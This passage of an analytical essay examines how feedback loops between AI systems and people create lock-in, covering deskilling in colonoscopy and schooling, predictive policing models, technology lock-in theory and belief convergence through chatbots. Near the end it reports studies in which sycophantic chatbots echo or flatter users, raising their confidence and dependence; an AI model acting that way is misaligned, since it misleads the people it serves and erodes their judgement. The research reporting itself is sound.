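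The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It used a different measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

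Neither group performed significantly differently after removal than before AI. This need not contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill may occur and then fade. If so, a clinic could give up the detector and its doctors would recover their skill, which matters a good deal for lock-in. Or the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the detector, may never have relied on it. The trial also can't exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced group, a fall from 28% to roughly 23% is within the margin of error, and two of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

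A person can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, then pupils practised and sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints and withheld the full solution. Compared with the textbook classes, pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils who used the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

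Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the tutor gave hints, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the ordinary chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time. But pupils did no worse in the exam on problems where it had tended to make logical errors, which suggests that the harm came from copying rather than from wrong answers. If so, today's far more accurate models would not remove the harm. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. The experiment's main limit is that it took place at a single school, with the exam straight after practice, so it measured what pupils took from one lesson and provides little evidence about what they would know a year later.

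*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, people who solved fraction problems with GPT-5 and then lost access to it got 57% of the remaining problems right, compared with 74% for people who never had it. That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who did badly at the start, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the researchers screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. AI users who said they mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

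How people use the tool seems to matter more than whether they have it. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a gain in learning in a randomised experiment with 334 university students. The classroom results may be more worrying for an institution, because a hospital can wait for experienced doctors to regain their skills but can't fall back on skills that its junior staff never learned. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) fits a mathematical model of skill and delegation to the Polish and Turkish results, but two studies are limited evidence for such a model.

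### People with a stake in the system

A policy can create its own supporters, an effect political scientists call *policy feedback*. Paul Pierson set out the idea in the 1990s. A policy gives some groups money and a reason to organise, and it shapes what people see as normal or as their right. People also plan around it, for example when deciding what to study or how much to save, and these plans make the policy harder to change. State pensions are the standard example. Pensioners' organisations grew large partly because the pensions existed, and the organisations then made the pensions hard to cut.

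An AI system can also give a group an interest in keeping it. Poland's far-right Confederation party had 664,000 Facebook followers in 2021, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. Its head of social media told The Washington Post that the party owed about 70% of its success to Facebook. Most Polish parties complained about Facebook's ranking algorithm, and he too called it a "hate algorithm", but he also thought it was "not the worst thing". The party had a clear interest in the algorithm, though there is no sign that it campaigned to keep it.

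Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had relied heavily on Facebook, and in June 2018 senior Republicans in the United States met the company's executives to complain about the changes. But among the publishers who lost traffic, more than a dozen executives told Hagey and Horwitz that, after years of shifting policies, the 2018 change had finally convinced them they could not rely on Facebook. Policy feedback is probably weaker for AI systems of this kind than for pensions. A government usually has to pass a law to change a pension, whereas a platform can change its ranking overnight, so people have less reason to build their plans around the ranking.

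The companies that make AI systems have the largest stake. Matias and Wright describe how technology companies point to scientists' disagreements about feedback when they want to avoid regulation, and how Facebook's Nick Clegg argued for policing users' behaviour more closely instead of regulating algorithms. More recently, the industry has turned to elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The fund fits Pierson's account well, because its backers are using wealth from AI to try to shape the rules for AI.

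### When the change reaches the next system

Institutions adapt to AI systems, sometimes within months, but far fewer studies show that adaptation changing the AI system. The colonoscopy studies and the classroom experiment did not follow a detector or chatbot through to a new version trained on the changed behaviour. Fybish and Susnjak list the two steps, people adapting to a model and the model learning from the results, as different kinds of feedback. Each can occur alone, since people may game a model that never learns from them, and a bank's model may learn from records that cover only the loans its earlier model approved, even if nobody gamed it.

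Facebook's case includes both steps, but the documented feedback was balancing and ran through the company's staff. Publishers and parties changed their posts, employees noticed, and the company eventually changed the ranking. By October 2020, it had cut the weight of an angry emoji from five points to zero. In 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), it stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. Employees had warned about the problem in 2018, so the correction took two to three years. There may also have been reinforcing feedback, in which angrier posts trained the model to predict angrier reactions. That is plausible given how the ranking worked, but the newspaper accounts do not document it.

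Chicago's police had a reinforcing loop that ran without a committee's decisions. Matias and Wright describe software that ranked people for police attention partly by how much contact they already had with the police. Officers on patrol recorded whom they met, the software moved those people up the list, and officers who followed the list met them again. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, who had no criminal record, was put on the list after he was injured in a drive-by shooting near his home, and immigration agents detained him in 2017. Both halves of the loop are on record, but estimating its strength would also require knowing how far one extra police stop moved a person up the list and how many more stops followed from the higher rank.

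## When does feedback turn into lock-in?

A reinforcing loop can do harm for years and still be easy to stop. It turns into lock-in when three conditions hold together. The loop gain is above 1, so a small push grows. There is more than one stable state, so the push can move people into a different one, where they will stay. Switching back gets harder as more people use the system.

Suppose the share of pupils using the essay layout falls every year while it is below 40% and rises every year once it is above 40%. The exam then has two stable states, one where almost nobody uses the layout and one where almost everybody does. Near either state the gain is below 1, so small departures die out. Near 40% the gain is above 1, so small departures grow, and a few pupils can determine which state the exam ends up in.

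This also gives hysteresis an exact meaning. A campaign that cuts use of the layout from 95% to 50% has no lasting effect, but if it cuts use to 35%, use will keep falling after the campaign ends. How firmly the layout is locked in depends on how much the larger campaign would cost.

### Patrols that create their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a model simple enough to work through by hand. One officer covers two districts, A and B, with equal crime. Each morning the officer picks a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes, and adds any crime found there to the record. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, then puts it back with another of the same colour.

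Suppose each district starts with one recorded crime and every visit finds one more. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of visiting A | District visited | Records afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | B | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | A | 4, 2 |
| 5 | 2/3 | A | 5, 2 |

On the sixth day the officer has a 71% chance of going to A, although the districts are identical. If only one visit in ten found a crime, the same history would take ten times as long.

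Over time, A's share of the patrols settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records. If each district starts with one record, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. Chance matters less when there are more starting records. With 100 in each district, A's share will usually settle between 43% and 57%. But if heavier policing in the past left 60 records in A and 40 in B, A's long-run share will average 60%, even though crime is equal. The loop gain here is exactly 1, since on average each day leaves the shares where they were, so the loop neither amplifies nor corrects the old bias.

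The result changes if the crime rates differ at all. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, then with probability 1 the patrols all end up in B. This is a runaway loop, but history doesn't decide the outcome, because the same thing happens from any starting point. The loop is also extremely slow when the officer keeps every record. Starting from 100 records each for A and B, with one visit a day, B's share of the records would take about 8,000 years, on average, to reach two thirds.

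Runaway feedback happens faster in real systems because they discard old records. PredPol, software that Los Angeles and other American cities have used to direct patrols, learns from a limited window of recent records. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They ran the urn model on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. In one comparison of two districts, the one with more police records had 57% of the drug use, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting practically all the patrols. Discarding records also creates true lock-in, because a district whose last record has disappeared never gets another patrol. This can happen by chance even to the district with more crime.

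Residents' own crime reports do a good deal to prevent lock-in, because they come in regardless of where officers patrol. If reports get the same weight as crimes found on patrol, and the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the formula of Ensign and colleagues puts A's long-run share of patrols at 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. Even if reports get only a tenth of the weight, A keeps 38% of the patrols instead of none. These figures assume that residents report crime equally well in both districts, which Ensign and colleagues think is often false.

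They also propose discarding records in proportion to patrols, which removes the runaway loop altogether. Suppose the officer goes to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on the other 10, and finds one crime a day in either district. The police then discard each record from A with a probability of 90% and each record from B with a probability of 10%. About nine records survive from each district, which matches the equal crime rates. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. It also worked on PredPol, and only the input data had to change.

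In this example, the correction discards 82% of the records. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols increase would make the same correction without discarding any. Both methods work only if the police know where officers went and officers are equally likely to notice and record a crime in both places. If officers search people more often in A, the extra records will still count as extra crime.

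The same gap in the data can arise without police. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which understand native speakers better than other speakers. If those other speakers give up on the product, the company stops receiving recordings of them, and the next version may understand them even less. The paper also finds that some feedback loops reduce bias, so a loop is not in itself evidence of a problem.

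### When early choices decide

College admissions can have several stable states. A Microsoft Research post about a 2020 paper, *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making When Individuals Invest Rationally*, describes a university that keeps updating its cutoff score on the SAT, an American entrance test. Qualified students in a "blue" group score above 1200, while qualified students in an "orange" group score above 1500. The cutoff starts at 1400, so the university can reject blue students who are qualified. This gives blue students less reason to work for a place, and fewer of them become qualified. The university responds by raising the cutoff to 1500, which discourages them further. In the underlying model, which group does better can differ between stable states. A separate cutoff for each group may reduce the gap or entrench it, but subsidising the cost of becoming qualified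 raises the disadvantaged group's success in the long run.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how chance leads to one stable state rather than another. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't mind which side of the road they use. A dog running into the road might permanently determine which side everyone drives on.

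*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the published version of the theory. In its model, people arrive one at a time and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each technology also gains 0.1 in value for every person who has already adopted it. Economists call this increasing returns, and it might come from better designs, more spare parts or more people to exchange files with.

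Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each new adopter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which must eventually reach an upper or lower limit, here a lead of about 20 for either technology. Reaching a limit takes roughly 400 adopters on average, and an early lead of ten gives A about a 75% chance of winning. If the technologies instead lost value with use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, the lead would keep returning towards zero and the two would share the market.

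Neither technology is better overall in this example. Arthur used a second example, in which everyone has the same tastes, to argue that the worse technology can win. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so nobody ever chooses B. Yet a hundred people would get about 1,900 in total if they all chose B, compared with about 1,500 if they all chose A.

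With the same numbers, the cost of switching to B grows as more people adopt A. At the start, someone who wanted B to win would have to pay the first adopter 6 to choose it, the next 5.7, and so on. After 20 payments totaling 63, B would need no more help. Once a hundred people have adopted A, new arrivals can get 20 from it, and bringing B level would take payments of about 435. A subsidy that would have worked easily at the start would then have no lasting effect, which is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to undo lock-in.

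### Would anyone leave the better option unused?

If 63 is enough to make B win and B creates about 400 more in value, someone should be willing to pay the 63. This is the main objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. A company that owned B could sell it cheaply to early adopters and recover the money later. Even without an owner, people who could foresee how many others would join might all choose B from the start.

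They accept that past choices often persist. Some of that persistence is harmless, and some comes from mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people knew that a better option was feasible and still didn't take it. They think this is rare, because it requires someone to recognize the better option while nobody finds a way to profit from it.

Sony's Betamax video format had a head start of about two years in the United States, but this did not lock buyers in. They moved quickly to VHS, mainly because its tapes recorded for longer. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in, but a US Navy study that favoured August Dvorak's layout over QWERTY turned out to have been supervised by Dvorak himself. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the dispute, the economic historian Puffert cites an estimate that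 QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, but he accepts that changing keyboards would cost more than it gained.

*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) replied that the objection is circular, since it amounts to arguing that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. A change can be worthwhile for society without being profitable for anyone in a position to make it. Foresight doesn't always prevent lock-in. Arthur found that expectations about other people's choices can make it more likely, presumably because people who expect an option to win have one more reason to choose it.

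British coal wagons are a stronger example than keyboards. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small wagons that mostly belonged to the mines. Puffert reports research estimating that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The railways could save little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law made them either carry those wagons or compensate the owners. The wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both industries. Later evidence showed that few customers benefited from the small deliveries that an earlier study had used to defend the wagons. Puffert thinks the case may meet the critics' strict test, although nobody has worked out whether changing the law sooner would have been worth the trouble.

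The critics' argument is weakest for institutions, as they acknowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) point out in *Path Dependence* that people mostly don't choose governments or social institutions in a market, so no one can buy the better arrangement and sell it at a profit. In such cases, they write, poor solutions "might have considerable permanence". David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that institutions tend to persist because people coordinate through expectations formed by past experience, and because an organisation's channels and codes for passing on information last about as long as heavy machinery. Both arguments apply to the essay exam. Examiners, teachers and universities all rely on a shared idea of what a top mark means, and nobody can pay pupils to write original essays and profit from it later.

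So the objection works against many stories about products, but much less well against the cases that matter most here. The test of what people knew at the time helps determine whether they made an avoidable mistake, not whether they are locked in. An exam board that could not have foreseen the effects of its grader would find the grader just as hard to abandon as a board that ignored a warning.

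### A model of skill and delegation

A loss of skill is another way for the cost of leaving to grow with use. Park and colleagues, whose model the deskilling studies could test only weakly, describe it with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is people's skill and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. K is how capable the AI system is on the same scale as H. The equations for how fast skill and delegation change are:

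dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. A small constant ε, usually 0.01, lets people who have no skill left start learning again. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI system is better than they are and when others delegate. The parameters γ and δ set the strengths of these two effects, respectively.

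When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), or have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). A tipping point lies between these states, at a balance of skill and delegation that any small change upsets. As K approaches 1, the tipping point moves towards the state of full skill, and the two meet at K = 1. Once K reaches 1, any delegation, however small, grows until people depend on the AI system completely.

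The equations' behavior therefore changes at K = 1, but the paper's main result is a threshold near 0.85, which comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps. Final average skill was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, then 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to random fluctuations that push people past the tipping point early. The threshold probably also depends on where the simulation starts. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and already delegate about 10% of tasks, so an AI system with K = 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. At the same K, people who began near full skill and delegated very little should be able to stay that way.

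The paper also places real AI systems on this scale by dividing their benchmark scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 scores 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scores 0.96. But the ratio is capped at 1 by definition, so it can't show when AI has passed the point where the equations allow only dependence. People also don't delegate a task simply because a machine is better at it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, but people still practise chess because they want to play it.

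The evidence for the model is mostly about forgetting. For each of four skills, including colonoscopy and flying, Park and colleagues chose β to match one observed decline, which any model with an adjustable rate of decline could do. Their largest data set is the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international school test, from 2003 to 2022. The model fits these scores closely, but the fit uses internet access in place of delegation, and nearly all the scores come from before people had chatbots. The fit also takes delegation as given instead of calculating it from the second equation, so it can't test the threshold, which depends on that equation. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states, and they regard 0.85 as a hypothesis.

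### Does lost skill come back?

Their most alarming claim is that recovery is practically impossible. They put the time it takes at about 1/(αε), which with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 is 2,000 units of time. This is a mistake, and the first equation shows why. Take the AI system away, so that D = 0, and start from no skill at all. The time to reach a skill of H is then

t = [ln((H + ε)/(1 − H)) − ln ε] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

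For half skill, this is about 4.6/α, or 92 units. The figure of 2,000 assumes that people keep learning at their very slow initial speed, but in the equation they learn faster as they gain skill. A sensitivity test in the same paper gives a recovery time of 78 units, much closer to the exact answer.

In the equation, relearning takes about as long as forgetting if people learn and forget at similar rates. Under full delegation, skill falls from 1 to 0.01 in a time of 4.6/β, and recovering from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes about the same time.

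The recovery time in years depends on α, which the data hardly determine. For colonoscopy, the paper sets α to 1 and counts time in weeks, so a doctor would go from no skill to half skill in under five weeks. The fit to school scores gives α = 0.013, and if its unit is a year, the same recovery takes about 350 years. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because none of the studies behind these fits followed people while they relearned a skill. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial tested doctors after removing their AI detector and found no significant loss, but those doctors had never come close to losing the skill.

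Dependence lasts in this model because people keep delegating. If a country banned the AI system for a while and then allowed it again, people with little skill would return to it at once. With K = 0.9, the ban would have to last until skill had passed roughly 0.9, which takes about 6.7/α, or 135 time units when α = 0.05. At K = 1 or above, only a permanent limit on delegation would work. In the terms used earlier, this is lock-in that outside intervention can reverse. It would be irreversible only if nobody could keep the limit in place.

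Partial limits on AI use preserve only some of people's skill. In the simulations at K = 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, but they still lost most of it.

Some of the persistence comes from the modeling assumptions. Complete dependence is stable even at K = 0, where the AI system can do nothing, because social pressure alone keeps everyone delegating. Real people would surely stop using a tool that had become useless, though they might struggle for a while without it.

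### Which conditions can people measure?

Loop gain is probably the easiest to measure, at least where each round is short. A police force could send extra patrols to a few randomly chosen districts, then see how many more patrols the software assigned them the next month. It would also need to record which crimes officers found and which ones residents reported. The method works badly for slow institutions. An exam that gets a new grader every two years gives researchers only five rounds in a decade, and other things will have changed over that time.

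People can also estimate the cost of switching, and repeating the estimate every few years would show whether it is rising. Converting Spain's railways to the standard track gauge would cost about $5 billion, according to Puffert. Such estimates usually cover only the cost of switching now. David argues that they should also count the cost of keeping a bad choice, including everything people spend on patching it.

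It is much harder to find out whether there is more than one stable state, since nobody can rerun history. David asks historians to show that several paths were open at some point and that people would have stayed on whichever one they took. Comparisons between places can provide this kind of evidence. Railway regions that began with different gauges often kept them for a century or more, although engineers everywhere had access to much the same technology. Researchers could similarly compare schools or hospitals that adopted an AI system at different times or never adopted it.

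Researchers can measure how people forget and relearn skills by taking away their AI system and testing them several times afterwards. Finding a threshold in K would be much harder, because researchers would have to follow many similar groups for years, each with an AI system of a different quality.

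## Can people and AI systems lock each other into a belief?

Beliefs can form the same kind of feedback loop as police records. A chatbot learns opinions from what people write and repeats them to other people, and its next version learns from what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

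### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, μ. In every round, each of these N agents takes a new measurement of μ that is right on average but contains random error. An agent's *private estimate* is the average of its own measurements. Its *aggregate estimate* also includes what it has heard from others, and is the only estimate they see. Each estimate has a precision, which measures how sure the agent is of it.

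The *trust matrix*, W, is a table of how much each agent trusts the others. The entry in row i and column j is the weight agent i gives to agent j's stated precision. At 0, i ignores j. At 0.5, i treats j as half as sure as j claims to be, and at 1, i accepts j's stated precision in full. The AI system gives every person the weight λ1, and every person gives the AI system the weight λ2. People don't talk to one another, so the other entries are zero.

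If p lists the agents' private precisions and q their aggregate ones, each round follows the rule

q(next) = p(next) + W q(now)

This would be the correct way to combine sources if they were independent, but they are not. Suppose Ana tells the AI system that the answer is about 12. The system moves its estimate towards 12 and reports the new estimate to her. She takes the report as separate support for her view, becomes surer of it, and tells the system so. She has now counted her own evidence twice, and everyone else who consults the system also counts it.

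One extra unit of precision in the AI system adds λ2 to each person's precision, and each of the N − 1 people then passes λ1 times that amount back. The loop gain is the total the system gets back, (N − 1)λ1λ2. If the gain is below 1, the returned precision shrinks toward zero with each pass around the loop, and everyone's aggregate estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the returned precision grows exponentially while the precision of people's own measurements grows only steadily. New evidence soon has almost no effect, and the probability that the group ever converges on exactly μ is zero. The paper's general theorem covers any trust matrix and puts the threshold at a spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of 1. In this network, the spectral radius is the square root of the loop gain.

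Qiu and colleagues point out that for N = 101, lock-in requires only that both trust values exceed 0.1. If both equal 0.1, the gain is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold, and by their result people still find the truth.

The theorem also uses the wrong symbol, μ̂, which the paper defines as the private estimate. The proof in the appendix concerns ν̂, the aggregate estimate. The result only makes sense for ν̂, because μ̂ is an average of more and more independent measurements and so converges on μ whatever the AI system does.

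### How wrong does the group end up?

"False" in this theorem means only "not exactly true". With 101 agents and both trust values at about 0.105, the gain is 1.1, and the model's equations give a typical final error about 2% as large as that of a single measurement. A person working alone would need about 2,500 measurements to do as well. If both trust values are 0.2, the gain is 4 and the error is still only about 8%.

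So the group may be very nearly right, but it stops learning. At a gain of 1.1, about half the weight in the final estimate comes from the first 15 rounds. If those early measurements had all been off in the same direction, or if μ changed later, the group would barely respond to better evidence. The model rules out both cases by assumption, but they would probably cause most of the harm.

The threshold also depends on how the AI system combines what people tell it. With λ1 fixed, a large enough population always crosses the threshold, because the system adds up everybody's confidence. If it gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1) instead, the gain would equal λ2, and lock-in would require people to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a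 talk with five friends. They do not estimate either trust value for a real chatbot, so we can't use the model to determine which side of the threshold we are on.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a different threshold, in the speed of retraining. In its model, each person starts with one piece of evidence and never gets more. People repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to, while an AI system averages the whole population's beliefs and reports the result back. Everyone ends up agreeing, and the paper examines how far their consensus lies from the plain average of the original evidence.

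The population consists of a majority and a minority, and people in both mostly listen to their own group. If the AI system retrains quickly, practically no weighting of the two groups' data reliably produces a better consensus than having no AI system, when it is uncertain how segregated the groups are and how much each relies on the system. If it retrains slowly enough, some weightings do. When the majority is twice the size of the minority and both rely on the system equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the consensus worse. Favouring the minority improves the consensus at moderate levels of segregation but can worsen it at low or high levels.

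Acemoglu and colleagues also show that separate AI systems for separate topics improve learning at any retraining speed. This result is partly built into the model, because each system learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and that group relies on it most. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, slower retraining would not move the threshold, but it would let people gather more evidence before their beliefs became fixed.

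### Would nobody notice the echo?

Qiu and colleagues assume that people never learn that the AI system is echoing them. If people did learn this, the natural response would be to subtract their own earlier opinion from what the system told them. This would hardly help, because each person's opinion also comes back to them through everyone else who has consulted the system. The gain would fall only from (N − 1)λ1λ2 to (N − 2)λ1λ2, a drop of 1% in a group of 101. To reduce it substantially, people would have to trust the system less in general, or its developer would have to remove what the system had taught each person from that person's answers.

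The lock-in would end if trust fell enough to bring the gain below 1, because the old echoes would fade and new measurements would begin to count again. After 100 rounds at a gain of 1.1, the surplus confidence would take about 90 rounds at 0.9 to wear off. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues let trust vary, but they prove lock-in only if trust changes slowly and the gain always stays above some fixed number greater than 1. They formally define lock-in as irreversible, but the belief in their model can be reversed with difficulty, unless nothing can ever reduce people's trust.

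People seem to trust AI systems more when the systems echo their beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind some number sequences with a chatbot's help. Chatbots that supplied examples fitting the user's guess made people more confident and less likely to find the rule. Random examples of the true rule worked better because they sometimes contradicted the guess. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises an experimental paper by Cheng and colleagues (Science, 2026), in which flattering answers increased users' trust in AI systems and their dependence on them. Claude users also gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations, which fits the same pattern.

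Warnings can make people somewhat less likely to adopt an AI system's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers classified images of invented tissue samples, first 60 with help from an AI system that made systematic errors and then 25 without it. Those who had read that the system was wrong 20% of the time picked up less of its bias than those who had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also reduced the bias, but even people who had read the warning made more errors than people who never had the system's help. The samples had only two colours and the system's mistakes were easy to see. Warnings would probably help less when a system echoes a person's own opinion, because the echo looks like agreement.

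A model may be able to track evidence better than its users can. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on invented reports, some of which contained new evidence while others repeated old evidence. After eight repetitions of the same evidence, the models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than that of models with ordinary training, and they responded to new evidence about as well as those models did. However, the prompts stated where each report came from. Opinions in a chatbot's training data have no such labels, and working out which of them began with a chatbot is probably harder than learning to discount repeated evidence.

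### A simulation and a year of ChatGPT messages

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people and the authority they consult, using copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents started with opinions on one of four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw the agents' opinions and gave its own, and the agents then revised theirs. Another model scored every opinion from 0 (one extreme position) to 1 (the other). On each topic, the agents' opinions ended up close together, near either 0.1 or 0.9.

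The agents' agreement is more informative than how extreme their positions were, because the instructions made it hard to settle on 0.5. The instructions told agents to take an unambiguous stance, forbade them to call the topic complex, limited them to fewer than ten words, and described the authority as an expert. Real people may agree less readily than copies of one model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while groups that included people kept a better balance.

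The real conversations come from WildChat, a data set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with similar concepts on nearby branches. A set of messages counts as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it are usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5% of the total.

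Over the year, diversity on the main measure fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers repeated the test with five other measures or selections of data, and three of the six results for GPT-3.5 showed a significant rise.

The better evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If each new version has learned from people whom earlier versions influenced, diversity might start to fall faster at each switch. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend at a switch is a hint that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches that had enough data.

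The researchers then compared each user's messages before and after the switches, for the most active 1% of users. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). The two significant measures use the same division of concepts into topics, so they are not really independent.

Even a clear drop at the switch to a new version would not prove that beliefs had passed from users to the model and back. The new version may write differently or handle different tasks well, and people may then bring it different questions. Any of these changes could shift the trend immediately, even if the new version had learned nothing from the old one's users. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

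Diversity can also fall without lock-in. WildChat shows what people wrote about, which is not the same as what they believed. A thousand users could all ask about abortion and disagree about it. Opinions can also become less diverse because people learned something, as when astronomers gave up the idea that the sun goes round the earth. Qiu and colleagues use diversity loss as an early warning, which is reasonable, but it does not show whether a belief would survive good evidence against it.

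The diversity of what people write with AI can also depend on their incentives. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), changing writers' incentives led them to use somewhat less of the AI system's text. Their final work was markedly more varied, though they put in barely more effort. More experienced AI users stuck more closely to the system's suggestions.

### One trip round the loop in the laboratory

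In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had already followed a small bias from people to an AI system and then to other people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people chose it 49.9% of the time at first, 56.3% while working with the network, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. The new group gave each initial answer before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

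The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the right answer is hard to predict, guessing the more common one improves accuracy. To check this, the researchers trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, and it showed the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it labelled every set "more sad".

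On these figures, one pass through the loop turned a bias of about 3 points into one of about 6, a loop gain of 2. But the researchers did not train another network on the second group's answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing. Some of their results also point to balancing feedback. When people worked alone, their bias towards "more sad" faded with practice. The bias did not grow when people saw other people's answers instead of the network's. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

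The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

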